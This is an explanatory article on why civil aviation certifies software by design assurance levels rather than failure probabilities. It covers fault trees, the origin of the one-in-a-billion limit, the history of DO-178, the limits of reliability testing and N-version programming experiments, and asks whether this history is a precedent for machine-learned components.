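# Design assurance levels in place of software failure probabilities, and whether they are a precedent for machine learning

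## What are failure probabilities and design assurance levels?

Before a new type of aircraft carries passengers, its maker has to show that dangerous failures will be rare. Engineers know roughly how often parts such as pumps, valves and generators break, and they calculate from that how often the whole aircraft would fail dangerously. Since the 1980s, civil aviation has given each program a design assurance level (DAL) instead of a failure rate. The DAL is a grade from A to E that sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the program, and it is stricter when a fault could do more harm.

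Aviation's treatment of software may be a precedent for machine learning. Engineers want to install components whose behaviour is learned from data, and some proposals for governing the most capable AI models call for numerical limits on risk. Whether the precedent applies in either case depends on why failure probabilities can be used for a pump but not for software.

### Severity and allowed probability

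The analysis starts with failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the whole aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure, regardless of which breakdowns or mistakes caused them. Early in a project, engineers go through the aircraft's functions one at a time, work out what would happen if each stopped or malfunctioned, and sort the results by severity. Current guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, describes the severity classes and pairs each with a limit on probability (*System Design and Analysis*, 2024).

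| Class | Typical effect | Limit in words | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Probable: may happen in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote: may happen several times across a number of aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
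| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, an overloaded crew, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: may happen a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: should never happen in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure is one in a billion. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft, so the limit makes sense only as an average over a fleet. The average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The limit applies to each failure condition separately. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

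The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. The British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, so it allowed those systems one severe accident in ten million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) derives the same figure from the lifetime of a fleet. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If none of a hundred catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, each has to be rarer than about one in a billion hours.

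Rushby points out that modern types sell in the thousands and fly more. On the same assumptions, five thousand aircraft would log about 500 million hours, and a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would produce about fifty catastrophes. The FAA has kept the limit anyway, because safety in airline service has been acceptable with the limit and fail-safe design together. The agency does not regard the figures as goals for the accident rate, and they are not law. The regulation that the guidance explains, which the agency revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), sets the limits for the classes in words, and the numbers are an aid to judgment.

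### A small fault tree

Engineers often draw a fault tree to check whether a design meets its limit. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through its causes to basic events, which are mostly failures of single parts. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. At an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, and the probability of the upper event is approximately the sum of the lower events' probabilities when those are small. At an AND gate, all the lower events have to happen, and the probability of the upper event is the product of their probabilities only if the events are independent.

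The probability of each basic event has to come from outside the fault tree. For a part with a constant failure rate of λ per hour, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the probability of failure within t hours as P = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

Suppose an aircraft needs hydraulic pressure to move its control surfaces, so losing all pressure is catastrophic. It has two main hydraulic systems and a standby electric pump, and its average flight lasts two hours. (All the rates here are invented.) A main system fails if its pump breaks (four times in 100,000 hours) or its pressure line bursts (once in 100,000 hours). The standby pump also breaks once in 100,000 hours, but because it sits idle, nobody would notice until mechanics test it, which they do every 100 hours.

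| Event | Calculation | Probability in one flight |
|---|---|---|
| One main system fails (OR) | (4 + 1) × 10⁻⁵ per hour × 2 hours | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both main systems fail (AND) | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Standby pump is already broken, at worst | 10⁻⁵ per hour × 100 hours | 10⁻³ |
| All pressure is lost (AND) | 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Dividing by the two hours of the flight gives the rate per flight hour. With only the two main systems, the rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit, which is too high because the FAA's phrase "on the order of" normally allows only a factor of three. The standby pump lowers the rate to 5 × 10⁻¹², well below the limit. An aircraft can meet a limit of one in a billion, although none of its parts comes near that figure, because the failure probabilities of redundant systems are multiplied together.

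It is also where the method is weakest. Suppose that contaminated fluid could disable all three pumps, and that this happens once in ten million flights. That event would be ten thousand times likelier than everything in the table, and would alone put the design at fifty times the limit. An AND gate gives no protection if one event always brings the other with it. NASA calls results of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" and a sign that the analyst has overlooked likelier ways for the failure to happen. Aviation's own limit is exactly 10⁻⁹, so the criticism applies to it. The FAA partly agrees, since it generally considers a calculation insufficient, on its own, to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

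### Random and systematic failures

In a real analysis, the rates would come from experience with pumps in use. Seals harden and bearings wear, so out of ten thousand pumps of one make, a few will fail each month. Nobody can predict which ones, but engineers with good records can count them. Such a breakdown is called a random failure. It has a physical cause, and engineers can measure its rate across many similar parts. They usually treat the rate as constant, which requires screening out badly made parts at the start and replacing ageing ones before wear raises the rate.

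Even these numbers can be less certain than they look. A sample of Space Shuttle data printed by NASA gives a small pressure-relief disk a leakage rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with no failures and no hours of exposure entered for it. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of fifteen in either direction. Still, more records would make such an estimate more precise.

Now suppose a small computer controls each of the three pumps, and all three run the same program. One wrong line in the program shuts a pump down whenever two sensor readings arrive in an unusual order. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Every copy of the program contains the mistake and the failure isn't caused by wear, so replacing a computer with a new one running the same program doesn't prevent it.

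In one real case, on the Boeing 787, each engine-mounted generator had a control unit whose software contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. (The interval fits a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second, which overflows after 248.55 days.) On overflow, the control unit went into a protective mode and its generator stopped supplying power. The aircraft had four such units so that it could survive the loss of one or two. But if all four had been switched on at the same time, they would all have shut down at the same time, in any phase of flight. The FAA warned in the Federal Register (2015) that losing all alternating current could result in loss of control of the aircraft.

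Boeing found the fault in a laboratory. A fault tree that treated the four control units as independent, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, would have put the chance of losing all four in that hour at 10⁻²⁰. In fact, the fault was certain to shut down all four after 248 days of continuous power, and could not do so if the crew switched everything off each month. The FAA therefore first required airlines to cut the power at least every 120 days, which took an hour and cost an estimated $85 each time. Replacing a control unit with another of the same design would not have removed the fault, and three years later the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the original requirement with one to install new software.

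In the invented aircraft, the event "program shuts down all pumps" is enough on its own to cause the catastrophe, so it goes under an OR gate at the top of the tree. The total probability for one flight becomes 10⁻¹¹ + p, where p is the probability that the program does this during the flight. The design passes if p is set to 10⁻⁹ and fails if it is set to 10⁻⁶. Leaving the event out is the same as setting p to zero. The calculation can be done with any of these values, but none of them comes from counting failures.

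The probability p is real. It is the chance that the triggering readings occur in a flight, and it depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. But p is hard to determine. An engineer who knew about the wrong line would correct it rather than estimate how often it causes a failure, and for mistakes nobody knows about, no practical amount of testing can establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

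The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. The agency offers its probability figures only for causes that it calls "statistically controllable", which excludes software. It also does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on the mistakes of pilots and mechanics, and asks instead whether they will have clear warnings and a reasonable amount to do.

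### What aviation uses instead, and what learning changes

Aviation assigns software a design assurance level instead of estimating its probability of failure. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively. When a system has too many possible states for that, the FAA accepts planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with a rigour that depends on how bad the consequences of a malfunction would be. In DO-178, the industry's guidelines for airborne software, level A is for programs whose failure could lead to a catastrophic failure condition, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for those with no effect on safety. The pump program above would be level A, so its developers would have to give the regulator extensive evidence that the code meets its requirements, but no estimate of p. Process-based assurance is confidence of this kind, which comes from how people developed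 and checked a system rather than from a measured failure rate. The severity class determines both the level and the probability limit, but no formula converts one into the other. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should justify trust in a lower rate of failure.

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes out the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Developers hope the model will also do well on inputs outside those examples. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system in which a camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds images to a neural network that detects No Entry signs, and the pilots are warned when the aircraft nears a restricted area. Pai treats the model, the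 hardware and software that run it, and the image processing before and after it as one component. The component's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work.

If the model does not keep learning in service, such a component resembles the pump program. The same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong, so its mistakes are systematic. But it also resembles the pump, because its developers expect it to miss some signs and routinely measure how many, which gives them something that looks like a failure rate. Pai notes that civil aviation has so far allocated numerical targets only to hardware, and expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. In the example, the target for missing a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, which is modest because the pilots are still looking out of the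 window and the failure condition is only minor. The rules are unfinished; the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

A failure rate measured on test images may be good enough for a warning that backs up a pilot. For a component whose failure could bring down the aircraft, the limit would be at least a hundred thousand times stricter, and the test images would have to represent everything the camera will ever see. If nobody can give a trustworthy failure rate for such a component, what may be used instead?

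## How did aviation stop assigning failure rates to software?

Civil aviation faced the same question with software around 1980. Regulators had never accepted a failure rate for airborne software, so "stop" is a loose word for what happened. When the FAA first issued guidance with figures for failure conditions, in 1982, it left software out. Researchers and committees looked for a usable figure for at least another ten years and didn't find one they trusted. The limits on failure conditions of the whole aircraft stayed in place throughout.

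### Where one in a billion came from

Early airworthiness codes prescribed specific design features. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes a rule requiring guards on chain sprockets to prevent the chain from jamming. Rules like this worked while aircraft systems were simple and mostly self-contained. The electrical system was the exception because several other systems drew power from it. US rules began to require that a system needed for controlled flight or a safe landing survive "any probable malfunction".

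In the early 1960s, automatic landing had too many connections and dependencies for that approach. The authorities began to specify a level of safety instead, and left designers to show by analysis and test that they had reached it. Concorde, which also had complex systems, hastened the change, and the method then spread to the codes for large aeroplanes in general.

Accounts of the arithmetic behind the limit differ. Vincent puts the accident rate of the 1970s at about four per million hours, four times Rushby's figure, yet arrives at the same allowance of one accident in ten million hours for aircraft systems. That allowance only requires new aircraft to be no worse than old ones if Rushby's figure is right, but it requires a fourfold improvement if Vincent's is. Keeping to the old rate would, on Vincent's figure, have produced a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for each failure condition.

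In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin (2024) quotes the calculation based on a fleet's lifetime from a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. Lloyd and Tye considered one catastrophe in thirty-odd years close to "virtually never". The hundred failure conditions are an assumption in every version of the calculation.

Rushby notes that the accident record behind the limit came from a generation of aircraft that relied much less on software. The calculation also divides the allowance among failure conditions regardless of cause, so programming mistakes have no separate share.

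### The circular of 1982

In 1970 the FAA revised its rule on aircraft systems to cover combinations of faults as well as single ones. The new rule used words such as "improbable", and manufacturers needed to know what they meant. The agency explained them in AC 25.1309-1, an advisory circular dated 7 September 1982. Advisory circulars describe acceptable ways of meeting a regulation without making them compulsory.

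The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) divided aircraft functions into critical, essential and non-essential. A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be extremely improbable, meaning a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less. For essential functions, the probability had to be 10⁻⁵ or less. Engineers generally needed a numerical analysis for critical functions, but not for a familiar design such as a duplicated control cable.

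In digital equipment, the FAA was worried about mistakes in requirements and design, and particularly about errors in computer programs. But neither it nor the industry had yet identified "valid quantitative methods for evaluating the probability of system errors". For software in essential and critical functions, the FAA therefore directed makers to follow DO-178, which the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics (RTCA), a standards body, had just produced.

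In the same circular, the FAA defined a failure condition as something that could result from errors as well as failures, and it counted mistakes in specification and design as errors. A programming mistake that could bring down an aircraft was therefore formally subject to the limit of one in a billion, but nobody had a method for showing that a program met it. In the 1988 revision, the agency defined failure conditions in terms of failures alone, although it still wanted engineers to consider the effects of errors.

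Analysts did not estimate a probability for human error either. The FAA told them to assume that mechanics would carry out required maintenance tasks satisfactorily, which means setting the probability of success to one in the calculation.

Accounts of the first DO-178 differ a little. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aviation software, traces the work to the late 1970s and describes a prescriptive set of processes centred on documents and tests. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), slides from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes it as conceptual, a statement of "best practices".

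### Graded effort, and a search for numbers

RTCA issued the second edition, DO-178A, in March 1985. It defined three software levels and required developers to do more work when the software's function was more critical. This was the start of graded assurance for software in civil aviation, seven years before the introduction of levels A to E.

*Design for Validation*, a 1991 conference paper, describes certification under DO-178A as mainly an examination of the development process and only secondarily a verification of the system. Reviewers checked that the documents were complete and that developers had followed accepted practices. Mike DeWalt of the FAA described taking "a slice through the whole system". The paper also quotes John Garman of NASA, who thought a software failure was as hard to predict as the next poker hand, a comparison that understates the difficulty because the odds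 of a poker hand can be calculated.

Some people were still trying to estimate failure probabilities for software. Prater, Hitt and Eldredge (1986) reviewed the available software reliability models in *Software Dependability Assessment Methods*, a report sponsored by the FAA. Such a model typically uses the record of failures during testing to estimate how far the failure rate has fallen as programmers remove the mistakes they find. The reviewers set aside models that ignored testing time, rested on doubtful assumptions or needed parameters that were too hard to estimate, and discussed nine in detail.

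Many studies of software failure rates had used old data files that did not come from real-time airborne software, and many researchers had found the popular models invalid. Newer experiments were better controlled, but they used only a few programmers and problems, and critics called them unrepresentative of avionics. Prater and her colleagues then formulated their own model and listed the data that avionics developers should collect for it. Twenty months after DO-178A, the industry's guidelines set graded levels of development work, but software failure rates were still a subject of research.

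### The circular of 1988

In June 1988 the FAA replaced its circular with AC 25.1309-1A, which hardened the wording on software and dropped the phrase "at this time". The agency now considered it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors, if any" that remained after design, development and testing. The circular's methods were therefore, in general, "not directly applicable" to software, and the FAA advised makers to use DO-178A. It also told engineers to ignore the software's complexity when deciding whether a system was complex enough to need a structured analysis, because other means covered the software.

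This argument against failure rates is incomplete, because the number of mistakes in a program does not determine how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once in fifty years, while a program with a single fault in a routine operation might fail every day. Even with an exact count of mistakes, the FAA could not have calculated a failure rate without knowing how often each one would cause a failure in use, which depends on the operational profile.

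The agency was nearly as strict with hardware when a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Even a long service record without such a failure was not enough to show that it was extremely improbable.

The circular also matched DO-178A's categories to classes of failure condition. DO-178B later divided them more finely:

| Function in DO-178A (1985) | Failure condition in the circular (1988) | Probability per flight hour (1988) | Software level in DO-178B (1992) |
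|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Catastrophic | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Essential | Major | About 10⁻⁵ or less | B for the more severe, C for the rest |
| Non-essential | Minor | May be above 10⁻⁵ | D, or E if there is no effect on safety |

The middle class covered a very wide range of probabilities, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, and makers had to agree on a figure with the FAA for each major failure condition. The FAA already wanted smaller probabilities for the worse of these conditions, which later became the hazardous class.

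### DO-178B and DO-178C

The committee that wrote DO-178B tried again to develop numerical requirements for airborne software. It examined methods for estimating the probability of errors that remain after verification, but concluded that the methods then available "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed", at least not to the level needed for airborne software. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015), a mailing-list post by a NASA researcher, reproduces the passage.

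That passage is the best evidence that nobody withdrew an accepted failure rate, because the committee hoped to develop numerical requirements and so did not yet have any.

DO-178B, published in December 1992, contained no error rates. Its software levels do not imply failure rates either, so an engineer cannot enter 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree for a level A program. However, a manufacturer who wanted credit for a reliability model could justify it in the project's certification plan and seek the certification authority's agreement.

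DO-178C followed in December 2011 with a shorter passage. It dropped the old goal and the offer to consider a maker's own model. Holloway thinks one could reasonably infer that acceptance of reliability models had fallen since 1992. A change in wording supports this inference. The earlier committee found that the methods did not give the confidence aviation needs, while the later one wrote, without that qualification, that they do not give results in which confidence can be placed.

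But the later passage is also narrower. It covers predictions from development data, such as a program's structure or the rate at which its developers find defects, but not estimates from running the finished program for a long time. There was also little desire for a stricter standard. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), DO-178B had struck an appropriate balance between the effort of compliance and the resulting confidence, so there was no need to make compliance harder.

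### The reasons that came later

The papers people now cite for this policy came after it. In January 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that showing such low failure rates would take impractical amounts of testing. Their article appeared a month after DO-178B and more than ten years after the FAA's first circular. Littlewood and Strigini published theirs that November.

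Butler and Finelli quote researchers who had already expressed the underlying doubts. In 1982, however, the FAA reported that no valid method existed, without offering a statistical proof, and adopted the best alternative it had. The wording of DO-178B suggests that the committee would have wanted to use a convincing method if someone had produced one in the following decade.

IEC 61508, the industrial standard that ties safety integrity levels to bands of failure probability, was published later, between 1998 and 2000, so aviation did not take its levels from it.

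### What aviation gave up and what it kept

The numerical limits remained through every revision. The FAA repeated 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in 1988, and its current circular, from 2024, has limits for the whole aircraft. Engineers still calculate the probability of hardware failures, and the severity of a failure still determines how much evidence a maker must produce.

The agency also kept the principle of fail-safe design, which partly serves the purpose a software failure rate might have served. In 1988 it asked designers to make systems that tolerate foreseeable design and maintenance errors, and to prevent any single event, including a human or machine error, from disabling several redundant channels. An engineer can do this without knowing how likely any such event is, for example by providing a backup that does not depend on the same program.

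When aviation stopped assigning failure rates to software, it gave up the possibility of a total failure probability that includes every cause. Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit of 10⁻⁹ for civil aircraft as "excluding software faults".

Littlewood and Strigini argued that if engineers treat the rest of the risk numerically, it is unreasonable to exempt software, and that makers should have to demonstrate convincingly that it meets the requirement. Other safety-critical computers did have numerical targets. A key computer in the FAA's planned air traffic control system could be unavailable for no more than about three seconds a year, and a processor for urban trains had to have a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded, like the committee they disagreed with, that no existing method could show that complex software met such targets.

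## Why can testing not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours?

The obvious way to measure a program's failure rate is to run it for a long time and count the failures. Some engineers object to measuring a failure rate at all, on the grounds that a program either contains a mistake or doesn't. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe mechanical engineers who ask for a program's reliability and are dissatisfied when told it is either one or zero.

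Butler and Finelli accept this, but a program in use receives its inputs from an unpredictable world. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, blames the confusion on the word "systematic". The word describes the fully determined way a fault leads to a failure, but when the triggering inputs will arrive is uncertain. A failure rate is therefore meaningful for software, but only for a given operational profile. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

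### From one input to a billion hours

Suppose a program has a probability p of giving a wrong answer on any one input, and that p never changes. The chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the program handles K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure within t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

If a program handles K inputs per hour and has probability p of giving a wrong answer to each, its failures follow the same formula as those of a pump with a constant failure rate λ, where λ = Kp. A flight control program handles about ten inputs per second, or 36,000 per hour. To fail less than once in a billion hours, it must give fewer than one wrong answer per 36 trillion inputs.

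If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt). At a rate of 3/t, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, and at higher rates it is lower. A test of t hours without failure therefore supports a failure rate below 3/t at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/t.

Showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. Any failure during that time invalidates the test. If programmers correct the mistake, as a precaution Littlewood advises treating the corrected program as a new one and restarting the count, because a correction can introduce a worse fault.

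Butler and Finelli instead calculated the average wait for a first failure. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and budgets for testing fault-tolerant systems rarely cover more than ten copies. A single failure would also be poor evidence of the failure rate. At aviation's limit the waits are a tenth as long, so 10,000 copies would need about eleven years.

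*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), a conference paper, gave the same test times a year before DO-178B came out.

Testing works for modest targets. Some safety systems act only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure their reliability per demand, meaning each time the system is called on to act, instead of per hour. To show at 99% confidence that such a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, they need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports a test of that size on the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

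### Which hours count

The zero-failure rule also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists several: the test inputs must have the same distribution as those in later use, the testers must notice every failure, and the chance of failure must not depend on what the program has done before.

A program with a long record of good service can still fail when its inputs change slightly. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's service records will usually not include that combination, but if a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will fail there. Developers also do not always know what their program depends on. In one assessment Ladkin describes, a developer had deliberately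 avoided relying on GPS and assured the assessors that the program did not depend on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor agree that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they object to the assumption that the chance of failure stays constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

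The zero-failure rule works reasonably well for one copy of software that fails after every four years of continuous running. After almost four years without failure, the rule supports a rate below one failure in about 11,700 hours, and the true long-run rate of one in four years is lower than that. But a thousand copies started on the same day would by then have collected 35 million hours without failure. The rule would support a rate more than 300 times lower than the true one, and all the copies would then fail together. Hours from different copies add up only if the copies meet different conditions, and the calculation for 1,000 aircraft depends on that assumption. The Boeing 787's generator software had a fault of this kind, which a test of 247 days would not have revealed, however many control units were tested.

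Ladkin thinks the condition about past behaviour is less restrictive than it looks. Many protection systems return to a fixed starting state after each use, so one demand has no effect on the next. But for an operating system that runs for months, Ladkin considers the method close to infeasible.

### Even odds

A 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the program is good enough. To calculate that probability, an engineer has to start with some view of which failure rates were likely before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

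If all failure rates are assumed equally likely at the start, then after t hours without failure the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. Suppose 1,000 aircraft will each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, or 90 million hours in all. For an even chance that a program never fails in that time, its makers would have to run it for 90 million hours without failure before the first delivery, which would take about 10,000 years on one computer. Few people would accept an even chance of a catastrophe, so the test would have to be longer still.

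An engineer who already has good reasons to trust the program may claim more, but those reasons must come from outside the test. Littlewood also distinguishes a program's actual reliability from the reliability anyone can demonstrate in advance. Some programs have proved extremely reliable over years in service, but that evidence came too late to help with certification.

### Extrapolating from corrected mistakes

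Reliability growth models estimate a program's failure rate from the failures its programmers have already seen and corrected, so they seem to make the long test unnecessary.

Butler and Finelli tried a reliability growth model on data from six programs that Nagel and Skrivan had tested repeatedly for NASA. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On this line, each correction cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs per second, their target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches after 23 corrections.

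But programmers can correct a mistake only after it has caused a failure. Once they have corrected 22 mistakes, the next one causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs, the time to find the last mistake alone ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These figures assume that the line continues, which favors the method. The failure probability falls by about three orders of magnitude over the six measurements, and the extrapolation extends the fall by another eleven. The line already fits badly at the last measured point, where it gives a third of the observed failure probability.

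Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, one command and control system had an estimated mean time to failure of 289 seconds. After 130 failures, the estimate was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long, although the system had by then run for almost twelve times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves reliability less. Growth models also generally assume that corrections work, or average out the effect of those that don't. Littlewood regards doubt about whether the last correction worked as an objection to relying on these models for a safety-critical program, whatever level of reliability it needs.

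### The exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing can show such low failure rates. The number of correct answers needed depends on how many inputs the program handles during a flight or a working day. If inputs arrive rarely and testers can run through them quickly, a short test can represent a very long period of use. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is still 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, the average wait for a first failure is as follows.

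| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| Ten per second | 1.14 million years |
| One per minute | 1,900 years |
| One per hour | 32 years |
| One per day | 1.3 years |
| One per month | 16 days |

The designer of a flight control system can't choose a lower row, because the aircraft needs at least about ten inputs per second. Programs with slower inputs also tend to do more work on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is optimistic. Testing also requires checking every answer, which can take longer than producing it. Butler and Finelli considered the exception real but of little use for the computers they were concerned with.

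### Three programs and a vote

Redundant copies of one program all contain the same mistakes. To avoid this, three teams could each write their own program from the same specification, and a voter could output the majority answer. This is called N-version programming. Airbus used a form of it for the slats and flaps of the A310, where two different programs ran on different processors and the system disconnected itself if their outputs disagreed.

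If three versions fail independently and each is wrong on a fraction p of its runs, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same run is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p². Showing that one version is wrong less than once in a million runs takes three million correct runs, which is five weeks at one run per second. If all three versions are that reliable, a majority vote would fail on about three runs in a trillion, or roughly once in 100 million hours. With five versions, the probability of failure in an hour would be well below one in a billion. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred, according to Butler and Finelli.

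Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for part of an anti-missile system, a program that examines radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, in Pascal, and each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

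Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and a recent repetition of it. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100, when 2.33 would have been enough.

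Some students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one, checking whether three points lay on a line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The specification did not cause either mistake, and sending the work to two universities had not prevented shared faults, which involved programs from both.

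Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, each version has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in ten thousand. Eckhardt and Lee published the general form of this argument in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller developed it further. The argument applies even to teams that never influenced each other.

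### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students criticised the experiment for years. They called the programming process casual, the problem too small and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and they argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

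Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently. A voter compares outputs, and in their own data, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had caused failures on the same inputs. As far as they could find, the UCLA study had not tested for independence. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. The 200 tests in Knight and Leveson's own experiment were only used to decide whether to accept a program, after the students had done their own testing.

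Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a NASA study of twenty programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one at UCLA. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the study, which also found that the versions did not fail independently. The remaining objection is that students wrote all these programs. Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might perform differently, but saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures from them. One participant in their experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still tended to fail on the same inputs as one written by a student with none.

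Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. Their result held for one small program, and they did not say that voting was useless. On average, a single version failed on 700 inputs in a million, while three versions combined by a vote failed on about 40, which made the system roughly seventeen times more reliable. The usual calculation, which assumes that versions fail independently, gives about one failure in a million from the same failure counts, an improvement of more than six hundred times. Hatton, working from the same data in 1997, estimated a gain from voting of only five to nine times. Either gain may be worth paying for, but nobody could have predicted it from the reliability of the separate versions.

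The method was rarely used because of its cost, but AI that writes code has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts in three languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake: they used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting among three versions lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program that produced more than half of all the failures.

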